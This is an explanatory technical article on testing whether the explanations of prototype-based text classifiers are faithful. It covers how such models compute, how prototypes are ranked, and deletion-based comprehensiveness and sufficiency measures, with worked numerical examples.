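# Removal and Perturbation Tests of Prototype-Based Text Classifiers

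## How prototype text classifiers predict and explain, and what a removal test measures

A prototype-based text classifier is a neural network that assigns a text to a class, such as positive or negative review, by comparing it with prototypes, which are vectors (lists of numbers) learned during training. Readers can't interpret a vector, so designers attach a sentence from the training data to each prototype. Each prediction then comes with an explanation of the form "this review is negative because it resembles these negative reviews".

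Designers usually present such an explanation as a direct account of the computation, unlike explanations constructed afterwards for a network that people can't interpret. Removal and perturbation tests check whether the explanation does describe the computation. A tester deletes a prototype, replaces it with the encoding of its sentence, or masks words in the text, and then measures how much the prediction changes. If the explanation identifies what produced the prediction, removing those things should change the prediction.

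The design comes from image recognition. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) classified handwritten digits by their distance to 15 prototypes, and *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) matched parts of a bird photograph with parts of training photographs. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming and Qu, 2019) applied the design to sequences, including customer reviews. Prototype classifiers built on pretrained language models began to appear in 2022. The latest extension, *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses prototypes to predict the next token in models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

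### From a text to a prediction

First, an encoder network turns the whole text into one vector, the encoding. Ming and Qu used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, and took its state after the last step as the encoding. Later systems replaced the recurrent network with a pretrained language model. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses BERT and BART. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) adds an attention layer, which gives every token (a word or a piece of one) a weight and sums the weighted tokens into the encoding.

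The classifier then compares the encoding with every prototype. Both have the same number of dimensions, so a natural measure is the distance *d* between them. Ming and Qu turn *d* into a similarity score, exp(−*d*²), which is 1 when encoding and prototype coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. Chen and colleagues use the logarithm of (*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. This score also grows as the distance shrinks. ProtoTEx normalises the squared distances and passes them on, so in that model smaller numbers mean a closer match. Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, got their best results from cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. They also learned a weight for each dimension, reasoning that a general-purpose sentence encoding contains much that is irrelevant to the task. Accuracy was higher with the learned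 weights in 13 of their 16 comparisons.

A linear layer follows. It holds one class weight for every pairing of a prototype with a class, and it multiplies each similarity score by the matching weight and adds up the products. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, write the result for class *c*, its logit, as

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{cj}\, s_j$$

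where *m* is the number of prototypes, *s* the similarity score and *w* the class weight. The product *w* × *s* is the contribution of one prototype to one class. Last comes softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the outputs are positive, add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities.

In an example from Ming and Qu, the model classifies the review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" as negative. The explanation lists two prototypes. The first, displayed as "good food but worst service", has a similarity score of 0.69 and a class weight of 2.1 for negative, so it contributes 1.45 to the negative logit. The second, "service is really slow", has a score of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1, so it contributes 0.33. If the positive class has a logit of 0.20 and no other prototype matters, softmax gives the negative class a probability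 of 0.83. Removing the first prototype lowers that probability to 0.53, and a removal test measures this kind of drop.

Prototype classifiers differ in whether they allow negative class weights. Chen and colleagues start training with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class, so resemblance to a sparrow prototype lowers the score for finch. Ming and Qu forbid negative weights so that prototypes can only add evidence for a class. ProtoTEx learns its weights without constraint. Many linear layers also contain a bias, a constant added to the logit whatever the input is. Das and colleagues set theirs to zero so that everything reaching the final layer passes through the prototypes.

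The readable part of the computation therefore starts at the prototype layer. The encoder, which does nearly all the interpretation of the text, is as opaque as in any other neural classifier, and Fanconi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model.

### How a sentence comes to stand for a prototype

Training for classification accuracy alone can leave prototypes far from any real text. Li and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training objective, one that pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training example and one that pulls every encoded example towards at least one prototype. ProtoTEx uses the same two terms. As a result, prototypes settle in the middle of clusters of training examples, close to some of them but usually identical to none.

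Li and colleagues made their prototypes visible with a decoder, a second network that turns a vector back into an image. Ming and Qu doubted that a decoder would produce meaningful sequences, so they used projection instead, which moves each prototype onto the nearest encoding of a training sequence every four passes through the training data. Chen and colleagues had done the same with image patches, taking the nearest patch from the prototype's own class. Fanconi and colleagues project at intervals and then hold the prototypes fixed for the last three passes. A projected prototype is identical to the encoding of its sentence as long as the encoder does not change afterwards.

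ProtoTEx and proto-lm instead leave each prototype where it is after training and display the text of the nearest training example. Xie and colleagues also call this step projection, which is likely to mislead because it changes only the text attached to the prototype, not the prototype's vector. As Koulogeorge and colleagues point out, the displayed sentence is then not used in the computation. Some distance also remains between that sentence and the prototype it is supposed to represent.

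The lookup can also return the same few training examples for nearly every prototype, which makes the explanations repetitive. Das and colleagues retrieved the five nearest training examples for each of their 20 prototypes and found only 17 different sentences among the 100 results. After they normalised the distances, the count rose to 88.

### Three claims in one explanation

The explanation of the pizza review contains at least two claims, and systems that highlight words add another.

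- These prototypes decided the case: the two on the list, and not others, produced the negative prediction.
- This sentence is what the prototype means: "good food but worst service" is a fair rendering of the vector with the similarity score of 0.69.
- These words made the match: "service" and "slow", say, brought the review close to the prototype, while "pizza" did not.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test. If someone attached a randomly chosen training sentence to every prototype in an unprojected model, the explanations would become nonsense, but every experiment that deletes prototypes would return the same numbers because the sentences are not used in the calculation. Deletion can show that a vector mattered, but not whether the sentence describes that vector. Testing the sentence requires replacing the prototype with the sentence's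 encoding and checking how the prediction changes.

Evidence about the sentence also doesn't show which words mattered. Even if a prototype exactly matches the encoding of "good food but worst service", the match doesn't show which of the five words brought the pizza review close to it, because the encoder mixes the words before the comparison. Fanconi and colleagues find the words with a separate procedure after the prediction. It removes tokens one at a time, each time choosing the token whose removal lowers the similarity most, and then highlights the smallest set that accounts for three quarters of the drop after ten removals. Proto-lm highlights the tokens with the highest attention weights. In both cases, the highlighting is a hypothesis about the encoder, and checking it requires changing words and running the encoder again.

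Koulogeorge and colleagues make a similar distinction between choosing the wrong prototype and representing a prototype by the wrong text, and they locate the two faults at separate points in the architecture. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) defend the more general principle that an evaluation should test what the explanation claims about the model, and they show that several standard measures differ mainly in the claim they attribute to an explanation.

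### Faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

All of these tests concern faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other, and being plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that sound right but had no part in producing the prediction.

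From this, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although every highlight was arbitrary. They also think that no explanation is perfectly faithful, and that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is.

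An erasure test is one way to put a number on that degree. It removes what the explanation marks as important and records the change in the prediction. The standard formulas come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Its makers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call such a passage a rationale, and use the same word for the tokens that a model or an explanation method picks out. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability the model gives to its predicted class for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

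$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

If a classifier gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.35 with the rationale deleted, and 0.86 on the rationale alone, its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and its sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Both are good results. The high comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the rationale, and the low sufficiency means that the rationale was nearly enough by itself. Lower sufficiency scores are better, despite the name. Both scores can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if the rationale was the real reason for the prediction.

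Many explanation methods score every token instead of selecting a fixed passage. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the drops. They also report results for random scores, without which the numbers are hard to interpret. On movie reviews, the explanation method LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights reached 0.037, practically no better than the 0.034 for random scores.

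The two measures can also disagree about which of two explanations is better. Suppose a classifier gives "the plot is not interesting and the acting is awful" a 0.90 probability of being negative. It might give "awful" alone 0.88 and the sentence without "awful" 0.85, since "not interesting" is still there. The sufficiency of "awful" is then an excellent 0.02 and its comprehensiveness a poor 0.05. The classifier might give "not" alone only 0.60 and the sentence without "not" 0.50, since that sentence half praises the film. The sufficiency of "not" is then 0.30 and its comprehensiveness 0.40, so sufficiency favours "awful" and comprehensiveness favours "not". Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur, and they argue that the choice between the measures has to depend on what the explanation is for.

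The example assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify in erasure tests generally. Words clearly violate this assumption, while prototypes come much closer to meeting it because their contributions to a logit add up, although the softmax that follows is nonlinear. This is one reason to apply the two formulas to prototypes instead of tokens, as Xie and colleagues did with proto-lm.

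### The argument that prototype explanations are faithful by design

Li and colleagues described the explanations of their earlier image network as "loyal to what the network actually computes". Das and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument for text. They quote Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, observe that a linear classification layer links the prototypes directly to the predictions, and conclude that explanations derived from the prototypes are "faithful by design". The zero bias supports the same argument, because a nonzero bias is the only way the final layer could favour a class without using a prototype.

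This argument is partly sound. In ProtoTEx the logit is only a weighted sum over prototypes, so a full list of the contributions would account exactly for the last step. But the sum runs over all 20 prototypes, and each explanation in the user studies showed five. Those five might account for most of the prediction, or they might just be the largest of many small contributions, and having a linear layer doesn't establish which. The argument also doesn't apply to the displayed sentence, because that sentence isn't part of the sum. This is the main complaint of Koulogeorge and colleagues, who argue that text models borrowed the reasoning of Chen and colleagues without the projection step that had supported it. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose definition ProtoTEx adopts, had also warned against inferring faithfulness from architecture. "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise,"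 they write, and they want such models to face the same tests as every other kind.

Das and colleagues also offered as support two user studies on detecting propaganda in news sentences, with 540 responses on 20 test sentences. In one, participants judged whether a sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59 per cent of the time with no help and 44 per cent with five random training sentences. When they saw the model's prediction and its five displayed sentences, they were right 84 per cent of the time on cases the model had classified correctly and 26 per cent on cases it had got wrong. The explanations evidently persuaded participants whether the model was right or wrong.

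The other study comes closer to testing faithfulness, because participants had to predict the model's decision, which Jacovi and Goldberg count among the ways researchers approach it. Participants predicted correctly in 50 per cent of cases with ProtoTEx's sentences and 43.3 per cent with random ones, where blind guessing would have given 40. They also did better when the model was right (57 per cent) than when it was wrong (43 per cent), as one would expect if some of them were judging the sentence for themselves. A gain of under seven points is weak evidence, and we cannot tell how much of it came from the choice of prototypes, the choice of sentences or the readers' own sense of what propaganda looks like. Das and colleagues reported no removal test, so their paper does not measure how much of any prediction the five displayed prototypes account for.

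## Ranking prototypes by their influence on a prediction

A tester must first choose which prototypes to remove. Proto-lm can have more than a thousand, too many to delete in every combination, so the tester ranks them and works down from the top. If the ranking is poor, the test deletes prototypes that had little influence on the prediction, and the tester can't use a small drop in the probability to judge the ones that did matter.

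The obvious way to rank prototypes is by similarity score. Das and colleagues order ProtoTEx's prototypes by their distance from the input and treat the nearest as the most influential. Xie and colleagues also rank by similarity in their removal test on proto-lm, which deletes or keeps the most similar 1 to 50 per cent of prototypes. Neither ranking uses the class weights, although the model applies them to every similarity score to make its prediction. The alternative is to rank by contribution, which includes the weight. Fanconi and colleagues explain each prediction by the three prototypes that contribute most. Ming and colleagues select the most similar prototypes but also print the weight beside each one, as in the explanation for the pizza review.

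### Where the two rankings part

Take an invented classifier with four prototypes that sorts reviews into positive and negative. For one review it computes the following numbers.

| Prototype | Similarity score | Weight to positive | Weight to negative | Contribution to positive logit | Contribution to negative logit | Effect on the gap between the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.90 |
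| B | 0.6 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.20 | −0.30 | 1.50 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| D | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Sum | | | | 1.20 | −0.05 | 1.25 |

Softmax turns logits of 1.20 and −0.05 into a probability of 0.777 for the positive class. A is the most similar prototype, but B contributes more to the positive logit (1.20 compared with A's 0.45), and deleting B lowers the probability more than deleting A does. The similarity ranking also puts C third, so a reader who saw the top three would think C supports the positive prediction, even though C counts against that prediction.

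The same thing happens in trained models. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the input is a short restaurant review praising the food and the kind service. The paper's model, Proto-Trex, ranks prototypes by similarity times weight. The top prototype has the lowest similarity of the four listed, 0.52, but its weight is 8.07, so it contributes 4.20. Its sentence calls the place a great hidden gem and mentions neither food nor service. The third-ranked prototype, a sentence about great food and phenomenal service, has a similarity of 0.90 but a weight of 1.21, so it contributes only about 1.10.

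Most readers would probably find the third sentence the more plausible explanation, but the model relied more heavily on the first. The ranking also depends on the final layer as well as the texts. After users shortened some of the prototype sentences, the hidden-gem prototype dropped out of the top four. The new top prototype had the same similarity as before, 0.84, but its weight had risen from 3.04 to 5.02.

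How often the rankings disagree depends on how unequal the weights are. ProtoPatient, a model that predicts diagnoses from clinical notes, has one prototype per class and no learned class weights, so there is nothing to rank within a class. In Proto-lm, the weight from each prototype to its own class is 1 at the start of training. If those weights stayed close to 1, ranking by similarity would order the predicted class's prototypes almost correctly, but it would still mix in prototypes of other classes.

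### Faithful Retrieval

Koulogeorge and colleagues require prototypes to be ranked by contribution, and call this requirement Faithful Retrieval. They argue that a prototype classifier's reasoning consists of calculating similarities and then taking their weighted sum, so a ranking that ignores the weights omits one of these steps and cannot be faithful. They support this with the arithmetic and with illustrations, but do not measure how often ranking by similarity alone differs from ranking by contribution in trained models.

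The method has two parts. First, an explanation that shows *k* prototypes must choose the *k* with the largest contributions to the predicted class *ĉ*:

$$\underset{j}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}{}^{k}\;\; w_{\hat{c}j}\, s_j$$

Second, every class weight must be positive:

$$w_{cj} > 0 \quad \text{for every prototype } j \text{ and every class } c$$

The first part changes only the explanation, while the second changes the model. For ProtoTEx, Koulogeorge and colleagues replace negative weights with zero each time the model runs. For proto-lm, they set every weight between a prototype and a class other than its own to zero after training. In practice, the rule forbids only negative weights, not zeros.

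They object to negative weights because a model can use them to choose a class on the grounds that the input does not belong to the others, which they call negative reasoning. Chen and colleagues had the same worry about their image classifier, where an undesirable explanation would be "this is a finch because it is not a sparrow". They still kept a weight of −0.5 from each prototype to the other classes while the network learned its prototypes, because it discourages a prototype from matching images of the wrong class. Afterwards they retrained the last layer with a penalty that pushes those weights towards zero.

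When negative weights are allowed, a list of the largest contributions to the predicted class can omit the prototype that did most to produce the prediction. Suppose the running example also includes a prototype F with a similarity of 0.8, a weight of 0 to the positive class and a weight of −2.0 to the negative class. The first formula ranks F below A and B because F contributes nothing to the positive logit. But F lowers the negative logit by 1.60, which helps the positive prediction more than B does.

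Negative weights also make "most influential" ambiguous. C pulls the prediction towards negative almost as strongly as A pulls it towards positive. The formula keeps the sign, so it ranks C last, whereas ranking by absolute size would put C just behind A. Either choice is defensible, but testers need to keep supporting and opposing prototypes separate, because deleting an opposing prototype raises the predicted probability and can cancel the drop from deleting a supporting one.

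Setting negative weights to zero makes the explanation easier to read, but it also slightly changes the model being explained. In the running example, the logits become 1.65 and 0.70, and the positive probability falls from 0.777 to 0.721. Koulogeorge and colleagues found a noticeable loss of accuracy in ProtoTEx when they combined this rule with projection.

Some negative reasoning may also be worth keeping. Das and colleagues point out that certain classes have no features of their own. A sentence counts as free of propaganda because it lacks propaganda phrases, and a search result is irrelevant because it lacks relevant content. For such a class, the correct explanation may be that the text resembles none of the other classes' prototypes. Das and colleagues gave the background class a single prototype so that the model did not have to recognise it only by its distance from the others.

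### One logit or the gap between two

Prohibiting negative weights does not fully repair the ranking, because a probability never depends on one logit alone. Dividing one softmax output by another leaves

$$\frac{P(c)}{P(k)} = \exp(\text{logit}_c - \text{logit}_k)$$

so only the differences between logits count. The effect of prototype *j* on the gap between classes *c* and *k* is

$$s_j\,(w_{cj} - w_{kj})$$

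Suppose the classifier has a prototype E whose sentence is "I ordered this last month", which could open a positive or a negative review. E has a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 1.0 to both classes, so it adds 0.80 to each logit, making them 2.00 and 0.75. The gap between the logits doesn't change, so the positive probability is 0.777 with or without E. But E ranks second by contribution to the positive logit, ahead of A. Both of its weights are positive, so Faithful Retrieval accepts it and displays it as a major reason for the prediction.

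Adding the same number to all the class weights of any one prototype changes no predictions, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. If A's weights were 3.5 and 2.5 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, A would contribute 3.15 to the positive logit and outrank B, but its effect on the gap would still be 0.90 and the classifier would assign the same probabilities to every text. The ranking by one logit therefore depends partly on how training happened to set the weights, while the ranking by gap is a property of the predictions.

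The same trick can make any set of class weights positive without changing the model's behaviour. In the running example, adding 0.5 to both weights of A, B and C and 1.0 to both weights of D removes every negative weight and leaves the probability at 0.777, whereas setting the negative weights to zero changed it. A weight's sign therefore has no meaning on its own; what matters is whether the weight is larger or smaller than the same prototype's weights to the other classes. A classifier with only positive weights can still reject a class by dissimilarity, because it can add more to another class's score instead of subtracting from the rejected class's score.

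Some training procedures can make the logit and gap rankings agree about the prototypes that support the predicted class. Ming and colleagues combine non-negative weights with a penalty on their total size. Among equivalent versions of a model, this penalty favours the one with the smallest weights, in which each prototype has a weight of 0 to at least one class. With two classes, a prototype that supports the predicted class therefore has the same effect on the gap as on the logit. The version of proto-lm with zero weights to other classes also has this property. For models without such constraints, the gap is the safer choice.

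With three or more classes, there are several gaps. In a five-class sentiment task, a prototype with equal weights to "positive" and "very positive" helps rule out "negative" but does not help decide between those two classes. A tester can rank by the gap to the runner-up, which is usually the class that would win if the prediction changed. A tester can also recompute the softmax without each prototype in turn and rank by the drop in the predicted class's probability, which takes little compute because the encoder does not have to run again.

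### Models that feed distances into the linear layer

All of this assumes that a larger score means a closer match. That assumption fails for the prototype layer of Li and colleagues, from which ProtoTEx descends, because it outputs squared distances. In their digit classifier, the prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 to class 8, by far its most negative. The farther an image is from that prototype, the more the prototype lowers the logit for 8. Li and colleagues explain that distant prototypes lower the logits of all the wrong digits, leaving the logit of the right one comparatively high. In a network of this kind, a prototype normally has a negative weight to the class it belongs to.

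Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the scores in ProtoTEx as raw distances, and the change they describe for Faithful Retrieval affects only the weights. The rule therefore multiplies a non-negative weight by a distance and selects the largest product. That product can come from the farthest prototype, and always does when the weights are equal. A prototype five times as far away as another ranks higher if it has more than a fifth of the other's weight. A prototype that coincides with the input has a distance of 0, so its product is 0 and it cannot outrank any prototype with a positive product, whatever its weight.

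Faithful Retrieval can explain a prediction with the wrong prototype. Suppose a classifier has two prototypes, a positive review at distance 0.2 from the input and a negative review at distance 1.5. Each has a weight of −1 to its own class and 0 to the other. Li and colleagues mention this special case, in which the nearest prototype decides the class. The logits are −0.2 for positive and −1.5 for negative, so the positive probability is 0.786. Adding 1 to both weights of each prototype satisfies the ban on negative weights without changing the probability. The positive review now has a weight of 0 to the positive class and the negative review has a weight of 1, so they contribute 0 and 1.5 to the positive logit. Faithful Retrieval would therefore explain the positive prediction by showing the negative review, which is less like the input.

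That answer is arithmetically correct, because the distance to the negative review does raise the positive logit. But readers assume that a displayed sentence resembles the input, and this one was chosen because it doesn't. The ban was supposed to prevent this negative reasoning.

In the version that Das and colleagues published, the distances go through instance normalisation before the linear layer. This ordinarily subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so a prototype closer than average would get a negative value. A negative weight turns this into a positive contribution, and ranking by contribution works as intended. Without the negative weights, no prototype closer than average can add to any logit, so prototypes farther away than average rank highest.

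Negating the distance, which Friedrich and colleagues tried as an alternative to cosine similarity, also only partly solves the problem. Larger scores then mean closer matches, but every score is zero or below, so with non-negative weights no contribution can exceed zero. A prototype with a weight of exactly 0, which has no effect on the class, therefore ties for first place.

Ranking by the gap does not help with raw distances, because a distance of zero means a perfect match. Deleting a prototype by zeroing its weights therefore treats the input as if it were identical to that prototype. In the two-prototype example, deleting the positive review this way raises the positive probability to 0.818, while deleting the negative review lowers it to 0.450 and reverses the prediction. By contrast, in the score that Ming and colleagues use, exp(−*d*²), zero means no resemblance, so setting a prototype's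 term to zero is a reasonable way to delete it.

One remedy is to measure each distance against a reference, such as the prototype's average distance from the training texts. If that average is 1.0 for both prototypes, the positive review is 0.8 closer than usual and adds 0.8 to the gap, while the negative review is 0.5 farther than usual and adds 0.5. The sum is still 1.3, but the nearby positive review now ranks first. With a reference of 0.5, however, the two effects become 0.3 and 1.0 and the order reverses, so a tester has to report which reference the ranking used. A cleaner solution is to train the classifier on a score that falls to zero as distance grows. The score has to be changed during training, because swapping it afterwards would change the predictions that the test is meant to explain.

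## Deleting and keeping prototypes

Once the prototypes are ranked by influence, a tester can delete the most influential ones and record how much the prediction changes, or keep only those and record how much of the prediction remains. For either test, the tester runs the encoder once on a text and stores the similarity scores, the logits and the predicted class. To delete a prototype, the tester sets its class weights to zero and recomputes the weighted sums and the softmax. To keep only certain prototypes, the tester does the same with the weights of all the others. The encoder doesn't have to run again, so thousands of these tests take little time.

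Deleting a prototype means zeroing its weights to every class, not just the predicted class. In the running example, A has a weight of 0.5 to the positive class and −0.5 to the negative class. Zeroing only the 0.5 lowers the positive probability from 0.777 to 0.690. Zeroing both lowers it to 0.587, because A's negative weight was also reducing the negative logit. Setting only the prototype's vector to zero does not delete it, because the zero vector is still a point in the embedding space. The text has some distance to that point, so the prototype still contributes.

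### What replaces the deleted score

Zeroing a prototype's weights has the same effect on the logits as setting its score to zero. The test therefore compares the real text with a hypothetical one that scores zero on that prototype, and the meaning of a zero score depends on the model. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe three kinds of score in text models: proto-lm inverts the distance, ProtoPatient negates it, and their version of ProtoTEx uses it unchanged. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) compares image classifiers that use other scores, including PIP-Net, in which a softmax makes the scores of all prototypes add up to 1.

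| Score | Example | What a score of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−*d*²) or inverse distance | Ming and Qu's model, proto-lm | The text is infinitely far from the prototype |
| Cosine similarity, from −1 to 1 | Fanconi and colleagues' model | The two vectors are at right angles |
| Share of a softmax | PIP-Net | The prototype gets no share of the match |
| Distance minus the average distance | ProtoTEx with normalised distances | The prototype is as far away as the average prototype |
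| Raw or negated distance | ProtoTEx with raw distances, ProtoPatient | The text coincides with the prototype |

Zero is a sensible value for a missing prototype in the first three rows. In the last row, which uses raw distances, zero means the strongest possible match, so deleting the nearby positive review in the earlier two-prototype example made the positive prediction stronger. The problem is worse for the keeping test, which sets the distances to all the other prototypes to zero, as if the text were identical to every one of them.

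If a classifier normalises its prototype scores, the tester can delete a prototype before or after that step. Suppose a softmax gives three prototypes scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their effects on the gap between the positive and negative logits are 2, 2 and −2 per unit of score. The gap is 1.2 and the positive probability is 0.769. Deleting the highest-scoring prototype after the softmax leaves the other scores at 0.3 and 0.2, so the gap falls to 0.2 and the probability to 0.550. Deleting it before the softmax raises the other scores to 0.6 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.4 and the probability is 0.599.

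The difference can be larger when distances are normalised. If three prototypes lie at distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, normalisation turns these into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the nearest prototype is deleted before normalisation, the other two become −1 and 1. The middle prototype, which had no effect on the prediction, now counts as a close match although its distance from the text is still 1.0. Deleting after normalisation isolates one prototype's part in the computation. Deleting before normalisation simulates a model that never had the prototype, but keeps the class weights that were learned with it.

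A third option is to replace the prototype's score with its average over the training texts. A score of zero implies that the text is infinitely far from the prototype, which is rarely true, and some prototypes are moderately close to everything. Suppose that A scores 0.9 on this review and 0.7 on an average text, while B scores 0.6 here and 0.2 on average. Replacing A's score with its average lowers the positive probability to 0.741, compared with 0.587 for a zero. Replacing B's lowers it to 0.562, compared with 0.438 for a zero, so deleting B no longer reverses the prediction. Most of A's contribution to this review is what it adds to an average text. Using a zero removes everything the prototype contributed, while using the average removes only what was unusual about this text. An explanation of the form "this review is positive because it resembles these reviews" is closer to the average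 version, but published tests on text have used zeros.

### The proto-lm experiment

Xie and colleagues adapted comprehensiveness and sufficiency from words to prototypes. For each text, they selected the *k* per cent of prototypes most similar to it and, separately, the *k* per cent least similar. They deleted each set by zeroing its class weights, and also tried keeping only that set. They used *k* values of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, as DeYoung and colleagues had for words. Koulogeorge and colleagues know of no work besides Xie and colleagues' that claims to show faithfulness in prototype-based models at the level of whole training examples.

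Let *L* be the logit of the predicted class with all prototypes present and *S* the selected set. The two formulas are

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{L - L(\text{without } S)}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{L - L(S \text{ alone})}{L}$$

As with words, a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Unlike the original formulas by DeYoung and colleagues, these divide by the starting value and use logits instead of probabilities. The paper describes both measures as percentage changes in the model's "confidence", which usually means probability, but defines the quantity in the formulas as an output logit.

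The test covered four tasks. In SST2 the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in SST5 it does the same on a five-point scale. In QNLI it classifies whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Xie and colleagues report mean results, which they describe as trends. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they deleted more of the most similar prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more of them. Deleting the least similar prototypes changed comprehensiveness relatively little, while keeping only those changed sufficiency a lot. They conclude that the prototypes influence the model's predictions and that the explanations are faithful.

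The deleted sets are large compared with what a reader sees. In separate experiments with one encoder, proto-lm's accuracy improved little beyond about 1,000 prototypes. In a model of that size, the smallest deletion, 1 per cent, would remove ten prototypes, twice the five that people saw in the paper's user study. Deleting 50 per cent would remove 500. A drop at 20 or 50 per cent is therefore evidence about far more prototypes than a reader would see.

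### Logits and probabilities give different verdicts

In the running example, with logits of 1.20 and −0.05, the two versions of each measure come out as follows.

| Prototype | Probability without it | Comp, probability | Comp, logit | Probability with it alone | Suff, probability | Suff, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.587 | 0.191 | 0.375 | 0.711 | 0.066 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.438 | 0.339 | 1.000 | 0.818 | −0.040 | 0.000 |
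| C | 0.881 | −0.103 | −0.208 | 0.321 | 0.456 | 1.208 |
| D | 0.839 | −0.062 | −0.167 | 0.401 | 0.376 | 1.167 |

Deleting B flips the prediction to negative. Keeping only B removes the opposing evidence from C and D and makes the model more confident than it was with all four prototypes, so B's sufficiency is slightly negative. The logit and probability versions of sufficiency disagree most about A. By logits, A's sufficiency is a poor 0.625, because A supplies only 0.45 of the positive logit of 1.20. By probabilities, it is a good 0.066, because A also lowers the negative logit, so keeping only A leaves a gap of 0.90 between the two logits, most of the original 1.25. The prediction depends on this gap, so the probability version is the better guide to A's effect.

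Prototype E from the previous section, the neutral sentence with equal weights to both classes, shows the opposite error. With E in the model, the positive logit is 2.00, and E contributes 0.80 of it. E's comprehensiveness by logits is therefore 0.40, higher than A's 0.375 in the original model, even though deleting E changes no probability.

Dividing by the logit causes a more serious problem when that logit is close to zero. Subtracting 1.3 from both of A's class weights makes them −0.8 and −1.8. The probabilities stay the same, but the positive logit for this review is now 0.03, and A contributes −0.72 to it. Deleting A raises the logit to 0.75, so A's comprehensiveness is (0.03 − 0.75) / 0.03, or −24. B's is 40. Subtracting 1.4 instead makes the positive logit −0.06 and B's comprehensiveness −20, although deleting B still reverses the prediction. A few such cases can dominate an average.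 If 99 texts have a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and one has −24, the mean is 0.156.

Probabilities barely move when the model is very sure. Suppose a two-class prediction rests on three prototypes, each adding 2 to the logit gap. The probability is 0.998. Deleting one prototype lowers it by 0.016, deleting two by 0.117 and deleting all three by 0.498. A tester who deleted only one prototype would conclude that it hardly mattered, although it supplied a third of the evidence. Probability drops are also hard to compare between tasks, because a model with no prototypes left falls back to 0.5 on SST2 and to 0.2 on SST5, provided the final layer has no bias.

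The change in the gap avoids both problems. A tester can also report the share of texts whose predicted class changed after the deletion, which needs no scale.

### What the linear layer settles in advance

A more basic objection applies whichever way a tester measures the change. In the final layer the logit is a sum of contributions, so deleting a prototype must lower the logit by exactly its contribution. Nobody has to run the deletion to find this out. If *c* is the total contribution of the set *S* to the predicted class, then, in a layer with no bias, the formulas for proto-lm reduce to

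$$\text{Comp} = \frac{c}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{Suff} = 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

The two always add up to 1, as they do in every row of the table above. Xie and colleagues write proto-lm's output without a bias, so by their formulas a rise in comprehensiveness and a fall in sufficiency are the same finding. Deleting the less similar half of the prototypes is also the same as keeping the more similar half, so one number determines all four measurements at 50 per cent.

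With probabilities, the sum is no longer 1, but the two measures are still linked. When there are two classes and no bias, both depend only on the original gap and on how much of it the set supplies. For any one text, the set with the higher comprehensiveness therefore also has the better sufficiency. The two measures can rank words differently, with "awful" having the better sufficiency and "not" the higher comprehensiveness, but they can rank sets of prototypes differently only when there are at least three classes.

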